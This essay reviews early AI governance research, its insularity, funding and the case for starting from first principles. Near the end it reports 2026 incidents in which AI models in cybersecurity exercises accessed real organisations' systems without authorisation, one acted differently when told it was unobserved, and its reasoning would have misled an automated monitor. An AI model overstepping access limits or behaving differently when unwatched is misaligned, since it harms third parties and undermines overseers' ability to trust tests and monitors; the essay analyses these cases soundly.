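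Encode Justice (2025), a youth-led campaign group, replies that companies could exploit weaker rules in countries left outside an agreement. This was not a strong objection for training the largest models in 2018, because few countries had the necessary data centres. It is stronger for testing and selling AI systems, as the Cambridge Analytica case suggests, and it will get stronger for training if costs fall. If a dangerous model costs $1 billion to build and the cost halves every year, it will cost about $31 million after five years. Many more countries could then host the training, and a single one with lax rules could undermine the agreement.

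Governments that had no part in writing an agreement may also refuse to join it. Mohamed and colleagues point to the 2019 G20 summit, where India, Indonesia and South Africa declined to sign a declaration on data flows that they thought ignored their interests. An AI treaty might not need their signatures at first, but it probably would once they could build dangerous systems themselves.

Another answer is moral and doesn't depend on costs. An AI catastrophe could kill people in countries that had no influence over it. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn accepted that exposure to this risk gives people a claim to some of the benefits. Since money can't compensate people who are dead, it is a short further step to say that exposure also gives people a claim to take part in the decisions.

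These answers show that the early researchers' choice of starting point depended on AI remaining expensive and on the leading countries looking after everyone else's interests. The choice wasn't necessarily wrong, but researchers could have examined both assumptions in 2018.

### New authors and new hosts

Some of the same people later worked on the gap. Robert Trager and Ben Garfinkel, whom Dafoe had thanked in his agenda, co-wrote the paper on voice and access with ten others, and GovAI lists it as part of its research. In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argued that spending on safety would help emerging economies to innovate, so they need not choose between the two.

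In April 2025, more than 2,000 delegates from almost 100 countries attended an AI summit in Kigali, Rwanda. According to Okolo and Raji, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the resulting declaration, which came with a proposal for a $60 billion AI fund. The African Union had already published an AI strategy in 2024. The risks listed in the strategy include electronic waste, data centres' use of water and the loss of indigenous knowledge, none of which was prominent in early work on catastrophic risk.

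In February 2026, India hosted a summit in the main international series on AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) described it as the first to be hosted by a Global Majority country, a term that roughly matches the Global South. The UN planned a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings in July 2026 and May 2027. Before the first meeting, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned against filling two days with scripted national statements.

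Development scholars would recognise the worry that civil society has little influence over AI governance. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* criticises the summits for giving civil society and academics only a limited role in shaping agendas and outcomes. TEDIC's *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective* calls the participation of southern civil society "largely symbolic".

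Formal negotiations have had uneven results too. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, but Okolo and Raji report that no Global Majority country had signed it by July 2025. Civil society coalitions have asked the UN dialogue for resources as well as a hearing. According to the Third World Network, they want a global public facility that would give researchers in developing countries access to computing power.

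### Phones as evidence for sharing AI

"The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology" draws on development research more directly than the early agendas did. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country. They argue that nobody deserves such bad luck and that sharing technology is one way to make people's chances fairer.

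They also have to explain why people should share technology instead of giving money. Arguing from human rights, they say technology has advantages over foreign aid, which comes with conditions and distortions. They cite Alberto Alesina and David Dollar, who found that donors tend to favour former colonies and political allies. As evidence that technology can do better, they cite several studies of mobile phones, including Jensen's on Kerala.

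The studies support a step in the argument, but phones are a favourable example, since people needed little training to use them and could usually see at once what they were for. AI that helps a farmer identify a crop disease might spread in the same way. An AI tutor that depends on skilled teachers and reliable electricity could disappoint, as the Peruvian laptops did. Donors can also attach conditions to technology as easily as to money.

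Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reject the idea that technology is always the best solution, and they leave how to deliver its benefits to further empirical work, which is reasonable for a philosophical paper. But their claim that technology avoids many of the problems of aid is also empirical, and research on absorptive capacity suggests that it will hold for only some AI systems.

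## Explanations for the field's insularity

The older work that early AI governance researchers missed was rarely hard to find. For example, Keith Hawkins, of Oxford's Centre for Socio-Legal Studies, published a detailed study of pollution inspectors in 1984, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened in the same city in 2005. Critics and insiders have proposed several reasons why researchers might not use such work. Most of their evidence is about AI safety as a whole, so it bears on governance research only indirectly.

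Some of the complaints about insularity come from inside the field. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the non-profit FAR.AI, reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked what big mistakes their community had made, eight said it was too insular. Two of them wanted more contact with universities, two wanted better relations with AI ethics researchers, and two objected to the jargon. Another two said that the computer scientists and mathematicians in AI safety undervalued other disciplines, which is the complaint closest to the one made against early AI governance research. One of these two, Gillian Hadfield, said that many of those computer scientists and mathematicians misunderstand human values because they don't consult social scientists.

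Eight of the 17 interviewees complained, which is notable because all 17 took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. But the interviewer chose them partly for their varied opinions and partly because they were easy to reach, so the count doesn't show how common the view is. It also doesn't show what caused the insularity.

### A few large donors

Concentrated funding could narrow what researchers read even if no donor intends it. If one foundation pays for most of the work on a subject, researchers write their proposals for its staff, and staff who don't know the literature on regulation won't notice when a proposal omits it. A public research council would be more likely to send the proposal to a reviewer who knows that literature. Donors who look for neglected problems may also discourage applicants from citing earlier work, because a question looks less neglected once an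 applicant lists forty years of research on it.

In December 2021, Cremer and Kemp collected figures on funding. Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had by then given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI. It had given FHI over $14 million and a new policy centre in Washington $55 million. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute its first $10 million, and the technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Some of the AI grants had nothing to do with existential risk. The figures show that a few rich people paid for a great deal, but because they are totals rather than shares of the field's income, they don't show how much a typical researcher depended on those donors.

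The same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is still the dominant funder. Transformer reported in 2025 that it had given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so it sometimes pays for criticism of the community it supports.

The foundation's reasoning may matter more than the amounts it gave. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) uses interviews and documents to study how effective altruists decide what to fund. In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, declined to recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety group, partly because few people with relevant knowledge endorsed the group. By 2016 he had changed his mind. He wrote that no existing field was "the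 locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI, and that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about them than Bostrom or MIRI's staff.

He was probably right about superintelligence, but the risks of advanced AI also include reckless companies, weak inspectors and accidents in complex systems. A donor who treats all this as one new subject will find no experts on it, even though several groups have studied parts of it for decades.

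### Recruits with the same reading list

Recruitment through effective altruism could have a similar effect. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how the AI safety community forms and sustains itself by examining how its ideas develop and spread through online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and related ideas had merged into a single "epistemic community" with its own values and ways of producing knowledge.

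Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues describe a typical route into AI safety. A computer science student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows debates on web forums and takes a job at an AI company. In an interview on the Overthink podcast, Ahmed said that recruits came mainly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They tended to read the same few books, by Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord.

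People who enter the field through books about why a technology might be dangerous can miss regulatory studies without deciding to ignore it. They look for answers in the works those books cite and the posts their friends recommend. If none of these mentions Ayres and Braithwaite, a newcomer has no reason to search for "responsive regulation". Longer-standing members can't help if they came by the same route. One of Taillandier and colleagues' interviewees said of the main advocates in effective altruism that "everybody is self-taught", but thought they had largely made up for it.

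Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately studied one community and did not examine others in depth. Their account makes the mechanism plausible, but it can't show that AI safety researchers read more narrowly than young economists, for example, who also share textbooks and teachers. Not everyone fit the pattern, either. Ahmed said that most of the people she interviewed were very earnest, and that not all of them considered themselves effective altruists.

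Disciplinary training also limits what people read, because they search for the words they already know. An economist studying why companies cut corners will look up "externalities", while an engineer will look up "safety culture". *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, including 32 who did technical work and 25 who worked on governance, and interviewed 17. The technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often and tended to place less value on research with human participants. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring disciplines together, and asked about research methods, not what people cite.

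The field's early texts fit this explanation fairly well. Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, applied the idea of regulatory markets from her earlier book to AI. Liu, Lauta and Maas, who applied the disaster formula to existential risk, worked in a law faculty in Copenhagen, and Lauta had written a book on disaster law. Dafoe, a political scientist, cited international relations and economics but hardly any research on regulation.

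The Windfall Clause has an omission that is harder to attribute to training. Cullen O'Keefe had trained as a lawyer, and the report examines American company law closely, but it never mentions the law of the sea. If training explains this omission, the relevant training must be narrower than a whole discipline, and an explanation that can be narrowed to fit each case is harder to test.

### Forums, preprints and short timelines

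A journal editor can send a paper on AI licensing to a scholar of regulation, who may ask why it doesn't mention Stigler. An author who posts the same paper on LessWrong may get detailed comments within hours, but mostly from people who have read the same things. Preprint servers let authors publish before anyone has reviewed their work.

The AI researcher David Krueger asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. According to Transformer, they told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write papers for those venues, and were too busy. The AI Alignment Forum admits only people who have earned the trust of existing members, and a job in AI alignment isn't enough to qualify.

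Limited evidence suggests that outside checking is rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent, and one person did all the coding. Nine of the ten papers discussed their own limitations, so their authors were not careless.

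Peer review would not necessarily have filled the gaps in the early field's references. Bostrom's 2013 article on existential risk appeared in *Global Policy*, a peer-reviewed journal, but did not cite Graham and Wiener. An editor who thinks of a paper as philosophy will probably send it to philosophers, who may not know the relevant work in other fields.

Researchers who expect transformative AI soon have another reason not to read work from other fields. If learning the main results of regulatory studies takes three months, that is about 1 per cent of the time left for someone who expects transformative AI in 20 years, but an eighth for someone who expects it in two. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people with such short timelines may feel they don't have time to write papers, and the same reasoning applies to reading them.

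Short timelines explain the insularity of researchers in 2025 better than that of researchers in 2016, when Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10 per cent. People with similar expectations had time to read work from other fields. Short timelines may therefore have prolonged the field's insularity after other causes had started it.

### Dismissal by academics

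Many academics did not want to engage with researchers in the field either. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most of them regarded AI alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies language models, compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that he might work on AI safety if he were a better person, but that he would lose his funding and have to support fewer students.

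Contempt from outsiders can make a group turn inward. Ahmed noticed that many people looked to the AI safety community above all for a place to discuss the subject without stigma. Dismissal also deprives a field of the supervisors, co-authors and reviewers through whom researchers usually learn about other fields. For example, a doctoral student whose supervisor worked on nuclear regulation would hear about Perrow even without thinking to look.

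Academics dismissed the community partly because of its own behaviour. Krueger wrote on LessWrong that unsupported claims on the forum led established researchers to see its users as overconfident beginners. If the community's researchers then avoided academic venues because academics looked down on them, each side gave the other more reason to stay away.

Dismissal, though, has two weaknesses as an explanation for the gaps in governance research. First, most of the hostile academics in these accounts were computer scientists, and there is little sign that scholars of regulation or accidents had rejected the field. Wiener even gave a public lecture at CSER. Second, researchers could still read the relevant literature even if hostile professors refused to supervise their theses.

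### The network of co-authors

The largest dataset on insularity comes from Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at 12 conference venues in machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics. Using keywords and then a language model, they selected 6,442 papers about safety or ethics, by 20,690 authors. Only 609 of these used keywords from both subjects. They then drew a network linking coauthors, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

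In this network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same camp. If the authors who worked purely on safety or purely on ethics had chosen each other at random, the figure would have been about half. The separation is incomplete, since just over half of the network's 4,564 authors had a mixed record, although a single keyword could be enough to put someone in that group.

Roytburg and Miller also say that the links between the camps depend on very few people. In their abstract, they attribute over 85 per cent of these links to 5 per cent of papers, but their results are for the top 5 per cent of authors by number of connections. To check whether the division between safety and ethics was responsible, they randomly reassigned the camp labels without changing the network.

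| Measure | Actual labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths between camps that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest paths between camps that run through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety and ethics authors connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The first two rows hardly change, so the 85 per cent figure is weak evidence of a divide between safety and ethics. A few very well-connected authors link almost everyone in this network, whichever groups one compares. The last row is better evidence of a divide, because authors in different camps are harder to reach from each other than chance would predict.

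Roytburg and Miller's study doesn't measure whether governance researchers cite scholars of regulation. It covers two camps within AI research and leaves out preprints, journals, law reviews and everything published before 2020. Co-authorship can also be a poor indicator of what researchers read, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge. Maas's 2018 paper on normal accidents draws heavily on Perrow, but it would add no links to a co-authorship network because Maas wrote it alone. The 2020 report by Brundage and 58 co-authors would add 1,711 pairs of collaborators regardless of what it cited.

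Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, cover more of the early field, since the 3,550 papers they analyzed include work from FHI, CSER and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They warn that when two groups share conferences but don't engage with each other, one can rediscover the other's concepts without citing them. But they compared titles and abstracts, which don't contain references, so they couldn't count how often this happens.

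A direct test would be to count how many governance papers on licensing, auditing or enforcement cite at least one standard work on regulation, and then check whether those papers use what they cite.

### Do all young fields read narrowly?

A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve effective altruism or its donors, is that the field was new. A new field has no textbooks and few senior people who know the neighbouring disciplines. Its members cite each other because hardly anyone else uses their terms, and they read more widely as the field grows and critics point out what they have missed.

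AI ethics offers a rough comparison, because it is also young but depends far less on the same donors. In Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship network, 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' collaborations were with others in ethics, compared with 73.5 per cent for safety. If concentrated funding were the main cause of insularity, the gap would probably be wider. But the two fields might differ more in what they cite.

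The field's later history is also evidence that funding alone did not cause its insularity. GovAI's researchers began borrowing openly from safety engineering around 2023, while the same foundation was still funding them. FHI's researchers also differed widely in what they read. Armstrong and Bostrom wrote about an AI arms race without citing any research on arms races, while Brundage wrote his dissertation on responsible innovation. His doctoral programme, at Arizona State University, was on the social side of science and technology, so his training explains the difference better than his employer's donors do.

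One could separate the two explanations properly by comparing governance papers from the same year on the same question, some by researchers on grants from these donors and others by researchers with ordinary university funding. Suppose 15 per cent of the grant holders' papers cite a standard work on regulation. If 17 per cent of the other papers do, the field's youth is the better explanation, but if 50 per cent do, youth can't be the main cause.

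Even a large difference wouldn't prove that money changed what people read, because donors might have picked people who already read narrowly. Comparing researchers' references before and after their first grant would help. If their references became narrower while those of similar researchers without grants did not, the likely cause would be the funding or the people it brought them into contact with.

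### Speed and trust

Some people also defend insularity, or at least value what comes with it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a very long time at the frontier of AI. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been hiring, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. One expert FAR.AI interviewed conceded that jargon can save time among people who share it.

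Independence from academic opinion had a bigger benefit. If Karnofsky had kept to his 2011 position and waited for established experts to endorse the work, the field might have received very little money until the 2020s. AI has since advanced so quickly that the delay would have been a serious loss.

Trust also makes people check less carefully what their friends tell them, however. Four of the 17 experts thought that too many people in AI safety adopted the views of a few leaders instead of thinking for themselves. The need for speed is also a better reason for publishing on forums than for citing little earlier work. Results about the newest model may be out of date in three months, but the enforcement pyramid has hardly changed since 1992, and a researcher can read about it one week and post on a forum the next.

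Reading existing work can even be faster than reinventing it. In 2020, a researcher wondering who should pay the auditors of AI companies could have read Duflo's article on auditing in Gujarat in an afternoon.

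## Whether advanced AI was new enough to start from first principles

Early AI governance researchers could defend overlooking decades of research on reactors, aircraft and chemical plants by arguing that advanced AI was different enough to make that research useless, or even misleading. Few of them made this argument outright, and Dafoe warned against reinventing good governance, but parts of the argument are true.

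### The argument from novelty

The argument has five premises:

1. Nobody has an operating record for AI that is much more capable than people.
2. Such a system could pursue goals, and could behave differently when it recognised a test.
3. It could work in every sector, while most regulators oversee only one.
4. AI changes faster than agencies can write rules.
5. A failure might be impossible to undo.

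The argument that researchers had to start from first principles because older methods don't apply to advanced AI holds only if every useful older method depends on past records, passive machines, fixed uses, slow change or the chance to correct mistakes.

Without a record of past AI catastrophes, analysts cannot estimate the risk as an insurer would, by counting past crashes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already rejected estimates of catastrophic AI risk for lack of past data in *AI Snake Oil*. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and one forecaster puts its probability at 0.01 per cent and another at 10 per cent. The expected loss is $100 million on the first estimate and $100 billion on the second, so a safeguard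 costing $1 billion would be worth buying only if the second is right. But engineers can still analyse hazards without past data, because they can start from a system's design.

More observation can sometimes make up for a missing record. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could similarly show whether catastrophic misalignment is a real danger. The comparison is weaker if the second premise is true, because observing an asteroid doesn't change its path.

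A system that behaves differently when tested undermines older methods the most, because it makes a long record of clean tests much less reassuring. But it doesn't defeat methods designed for human opponents, such as giving each user access only to what the job requires. Volkswagen's software also recognised tests, and researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by measuring cars on the road. Watching an AI system in real use is a similar check, though a dangerous one if the first failure could be catastrophic. Older fields have no way to find out which goals a neural network has learned. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem" and point out that developers can examine a system's internals. They may be right, but developers would need new methods to do so.

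AI's generality makes it hard to write one safety standard for a model, but electricity and computers are general too, and governments mostly regulated their uses. A model asked to write a persuasive email often has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more on email filters, safer browsers and staff training. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons because AI's risks come from interactions among capabilities, institutions and infrastructure. That is a good reason not to copy arms control, but the field of system safety also studies such interactions.

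Detailed rules that take years to revise fail when the technology changes quickly. Kolt and colleagues compare the sudden appearance of new abilities in AI models to water freezing. One of their examples is OpenAI's o3, which solved over 25 per cent of the problems in a difficult mathematics test. Earlier models had solved 2 per cent, and the mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain beyond AI for several years. Kolt and colleagues recommend adaptive management, an approach from environmental policy in which officials watch how a rule works and revise it. They found that the main AI frameworks allow for revision but don't specify what information should prompt it.

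Irreversible failure rules out learning by trial and error. It also makes liability less useful, since a lawsuit can't undo an extinction. Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, whom Narayanan and Kapoor follow, list four ways to govern a new technology: risk analysis and precaution before harm occurs, and liability and resilience afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience because nobody can identify AI's risks well enough in advance, while someone worried about extinction would prefer precaution because recovery may be impossible. Both sides are choosing from older approaches.

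### The law of the horse

Lawyers had a similar argument about the internet in the 1990s. Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, said in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996) that the internet needed no law of its own. Courts hear many cases about people who sell horses, race them or get kicked by them, but a student who read only those cases would learn little about contract or injury law. Easterbrook thought lawyers should first develop sound general rules on intellectual property and then apply them to computer networks.

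He used fast change as an argument against special rules. He expected what he knew about computers to be out of date in five years, if not five months, and thought legislators were especially likely to make mistakes while a technology was "galloping forward". This is a useful warning for anyone who treats novelty as a reason to design new institutions quickly, because people are less likely to design the right ones when they understand a technology less.

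Easterbrook's position was less conservative than his title suggests. He admitted that lawyers hadn't settled the rules for photocopiers, on which the Supreme Court had once split four to four. He also wanted two things that the horse trade had never needed: new property rights in internet addresses, and files with instructions for computers on who could copy them and on what terms.

In *The Law of the Horse* (1999), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig replied that the internet could teach lawyers something about law in general. He described four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the physical or technical design of a place. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, but a website's operator at the time could not. Laws against selling pornography to children therefore worked much less well online, even with the same wording. But programmers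 had chosen the design that caused this, and governments could press them to change it.

Governments could also use software to hide what they were doing. If a chat room admits only 23 people, users may assume the limit is technically necessary, although a programmer could have chosen 230. Lessig asked whether a government that regulates through such choices should have to say so. The same question arises offline, such as when officials design a road to keep people out of a neighbourhood.

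Easterbrook was right that much of the older law still applied, and Lessig was right that software deserved separate study. But Lessig found what was new by comparing online problems with their offline counterparts, which required knowing the older law. His success therefore gives little support for starting from first principles.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest recent case against starting from first principles. They consider AI a normal technology, a category in which they also include electricity and the internet, so they don't mean that it is unimportant. They assume that AI resembles past technologies closely enough for established patterns to apply unless there is specific evidence to the contrary. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to discard the older research.

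One such pattern is slow adoption. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to reorganise production around it. Safety problems can cause similar delays. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often do because they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such problems to keep AI out of the most consequential jobs until people have learned to control it.

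They also consider races to cut corners on safety an old problem. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies competed this way until regulators made them bear more of the cost. But even they, the leading opponents of a fresh start, don't think the older methods are enough to control AI. They recommend methods from system safety and computer security, such as automatic shut-offs, but also credit AI safety researchers with many new ideas, such as using a simple, reliable AI system to supervise a more capable one.

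They exclude military AI from their argument and reject the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent. A researcher who expects AI to outwit its supervisors could accept everything they say about electricity and still want a new theory for such AI. Much of the dispute over novelty is therefore about which AI systems people will build.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a LessWrong reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that a gradual impact doesn't prove that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. That is correct, but Narayanan and Kapoor present continuity as a starting assumption, not a proven claim. It is harder to say what evidence should make them give it up.

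The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the economy, but argued in 2026 that AI is abnormal because its developers don't know what dangerous abilities will emerge. He thought this uncertainty could justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from releasing some products. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for businesses to adopt it. Their argument about slow adoption therefore doesn't apply to misuse.

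Kapoor and Narayanan based their answer to misuse on the history of computer security. For years, automated tools had been better than people at finding some software flaws. The tools were free to download, and defenders used them to fix their own systems. The American government tried to restrict encryption in the 1990s, but the courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the adjustment was painful, with 15-year-olds able to bring down major websites in the internet's early years. Defenders eventually caught up because people could recover from the damage. The precedent is much less reassuring about an attack that kills millions of people before anyone can respond.

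### Lessons from the bomb and the reactor

Researchers can also learn from an older technology without assuming that AI closely resembles it. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology. She found that much of this borrowing doesn't depend on close similarity, though critics of the comparison often object that AI is software, that private companies lead its development, and that people disagree about its dangers. She identified three uses for such borrowing.

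- Concepts: researchers adapted the theory of nuclear deterrence to ask whether rival countries might hold back if each could sabotage the other's AI projects.
- Warnings: Toby Ord studied the Manhattan Project, whose secrets Soviet spies obtained despite strict security. He concluded that developers shouldn't leave safety work until just before they build powerful AI, because rivals would probably be close behind.
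- Imagination: after 1945, governments seriously discussed giving control of dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The plan failed, but it makes equally ambitious proposals for AI easier to discuss.

Comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ. Inspectors can monitor uranium more easily than software, so several researchers looked for a physical ingredient of AI and settled on advanced chips. They would have had less reason to look for one if they had dismissed the nuclear comparison at the start.

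The review can't show how often such comparisons mislead, because Hatz included only works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history. But it does contain evidence against the novelty defence. Katja Grace in 2015, and Zaidi and Dafoe in 2021, studied early attempts by scientists and governments to control nuclear weapons. Research that borrows from domestic safety regulation, including nuclear power regulation, is the newest of Hatz's four categories, and the works she discusses there date from 2024 and 2025.

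Some early researchers thought they could learn about AI from older technologies, but they studied nuclear weapons before nuclear power. If they could learn from the nuclear diplomacy of 1946, it is hard to see why AI was too new for them to learn from reactor inspectors as well. Narayanan and Kapoor consider nuclear power the better comparison for accidents with civilian AI.

In a related complaint, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) say that AI technologists compare the danger of AI to that of the nuclear age, yet decide for themselves how much risk society should tolerate, contrary to long-established norms. If so, the technologists have not adopted the nuclear industry's rules, despite the comparison.

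### The incidents of 2026

Four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 test both positions. During cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic's AI models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the misconfiguration was in another organisation's test environment. TechSpot quotes Anthropic as calling the incidents a "failure of operational security".

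Safety engineers would find much of this familiar. At Cali, the same letter meant different things on a pilot's chart and in his computer. Here, the instructions and the network connection gave conflicting indications of whether the exercise was real. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits. An engineer doing a hazard analysis would have asked what could happen if the isolation failed. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

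The models' behaviour is harder to explain with older theory. In the three incidents Anthropic studied closely, there were signs that the surroundings were real. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, with almost no checking, that the exercise permitted the attack. Another eventually realised its mistake and stopped. The third kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence, and in later experiments it stopped only when researchers made it unmistakable that they were real. Anthropic called the two main problems biased reasoning and recklessness.

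People make similar mistakes. Aviation researchers call it "plan continuation bias" when pilots press on with a landing despite signs that they should turn back. But Anthropic could run experiments on its models that no accident investigator could run on a pilot. Its researchers restarted a model partway through an incident, changed the evidence and watched what it did. They also showed other copies of the most worrying model the same evidence without the preceding events, and those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

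One result supports the second premise of the novelty argument. The same model was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Its written reasoning would also have misled one of the company's automated monitors into accepting that the exercise was simulated. This differs from a broken sensor, which can give an engineer false information but not reasons to believe it.

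Other results count against the more alarming version of that premise. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to escape oversight and no goals beyond the assigned task, and said the incidents did not reveal a new kind of misalignment. However, Anthropic was assessing its own models and could not find a single root cause. METR agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

A calculation shows why both old and new methods matter. Suppose isolation fails in 1 of every 1,000 exercises, and a model that gets out attacks a real system 30 per cent of the time. Then 100,000 exercises would produce about 30 attacks. Engineers could reduce this to 3 by making the isolation ten times less likely to fail, and AI researchers could do the same by making the model ten times less likely to attack. Together they would reduce the expected number to 0.3. But the calculation treats the two failures as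 independent, and a model that searched for gaps in its isolation would make both more likely.

Isolation also can't protect people from a system that needs the internet to do its job. In a separate incident, an Anthropic model took unauthorised actions on the internet after Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately connected it.

Narayanan and Kapoor had expected organisations to stop and redesign any system that behaved badly in early tests, before trusting it with anything important. Anthropic did add new tests and safeguards. In a simulation based on the incidents, the model that had worried it most took severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. But the original tests had already affected outsiders, and testing a system before people rely on it is a much weaker protection if the test itself can do harm.

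### New theory and old reading

The incidents support a limited claim that advanced AI was new. Researchers needed new theory about how AI systems acquire goals, how they interpret evidence, and when their behaviour in a test predicts their behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic describes the last problem as open, and the literature on reactors would not solve it.

But the need for new theory didn't excuse researchers from reading existing work, especially in governance. All five premises of the novelty argument are about AI, while governance research is mostly about the people and institutions that build and oversee it. Dafoe's question about how to make profit-seeking firms serve the public was an old one. A company with an unprecedented product still has investors, deadlines and reasons to choose a lenient auditor.

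Researchers also had to know the older methods to show which ones would fail. Maas, for example, applied Perrow's theory to AI and identified the cases it fitted less well. Someone who merely assumes that AI is different can't tell whether a method needs replacing, adapting or only citing.

The best remaining defence of starting from first principles is that older methods can narrow people's thinking. A safety engineer who approached AI in 2010 as another machine to make reliable might never have asked what would happen if it pursued the wrong goal very competently. Bostrom and others took that question seriously when few engineers did, and may have found this easier because they didn't start from existing safety practice. This is a good reason for some researchers to think about a problem before reading about it, but those who did could still have checked the older work before publishing.
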